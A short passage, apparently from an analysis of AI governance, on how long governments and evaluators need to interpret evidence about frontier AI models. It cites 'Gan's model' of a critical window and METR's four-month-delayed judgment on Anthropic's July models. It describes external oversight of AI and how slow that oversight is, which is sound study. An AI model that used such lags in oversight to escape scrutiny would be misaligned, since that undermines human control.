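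Governments would also need time to decide what the evidence meant. In Gan's model every discovery is true and public, but real evidence is rarely so clear. METR wrote that much of what it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to read it. It published its judgment on the July models on 5 November, almost four months after the date it covered. Part of that delay came from setting up a new kind of assessment, and later ones may be faster. But the delay was more than half of Gan's critical window, even though Anthropic was cooperating.
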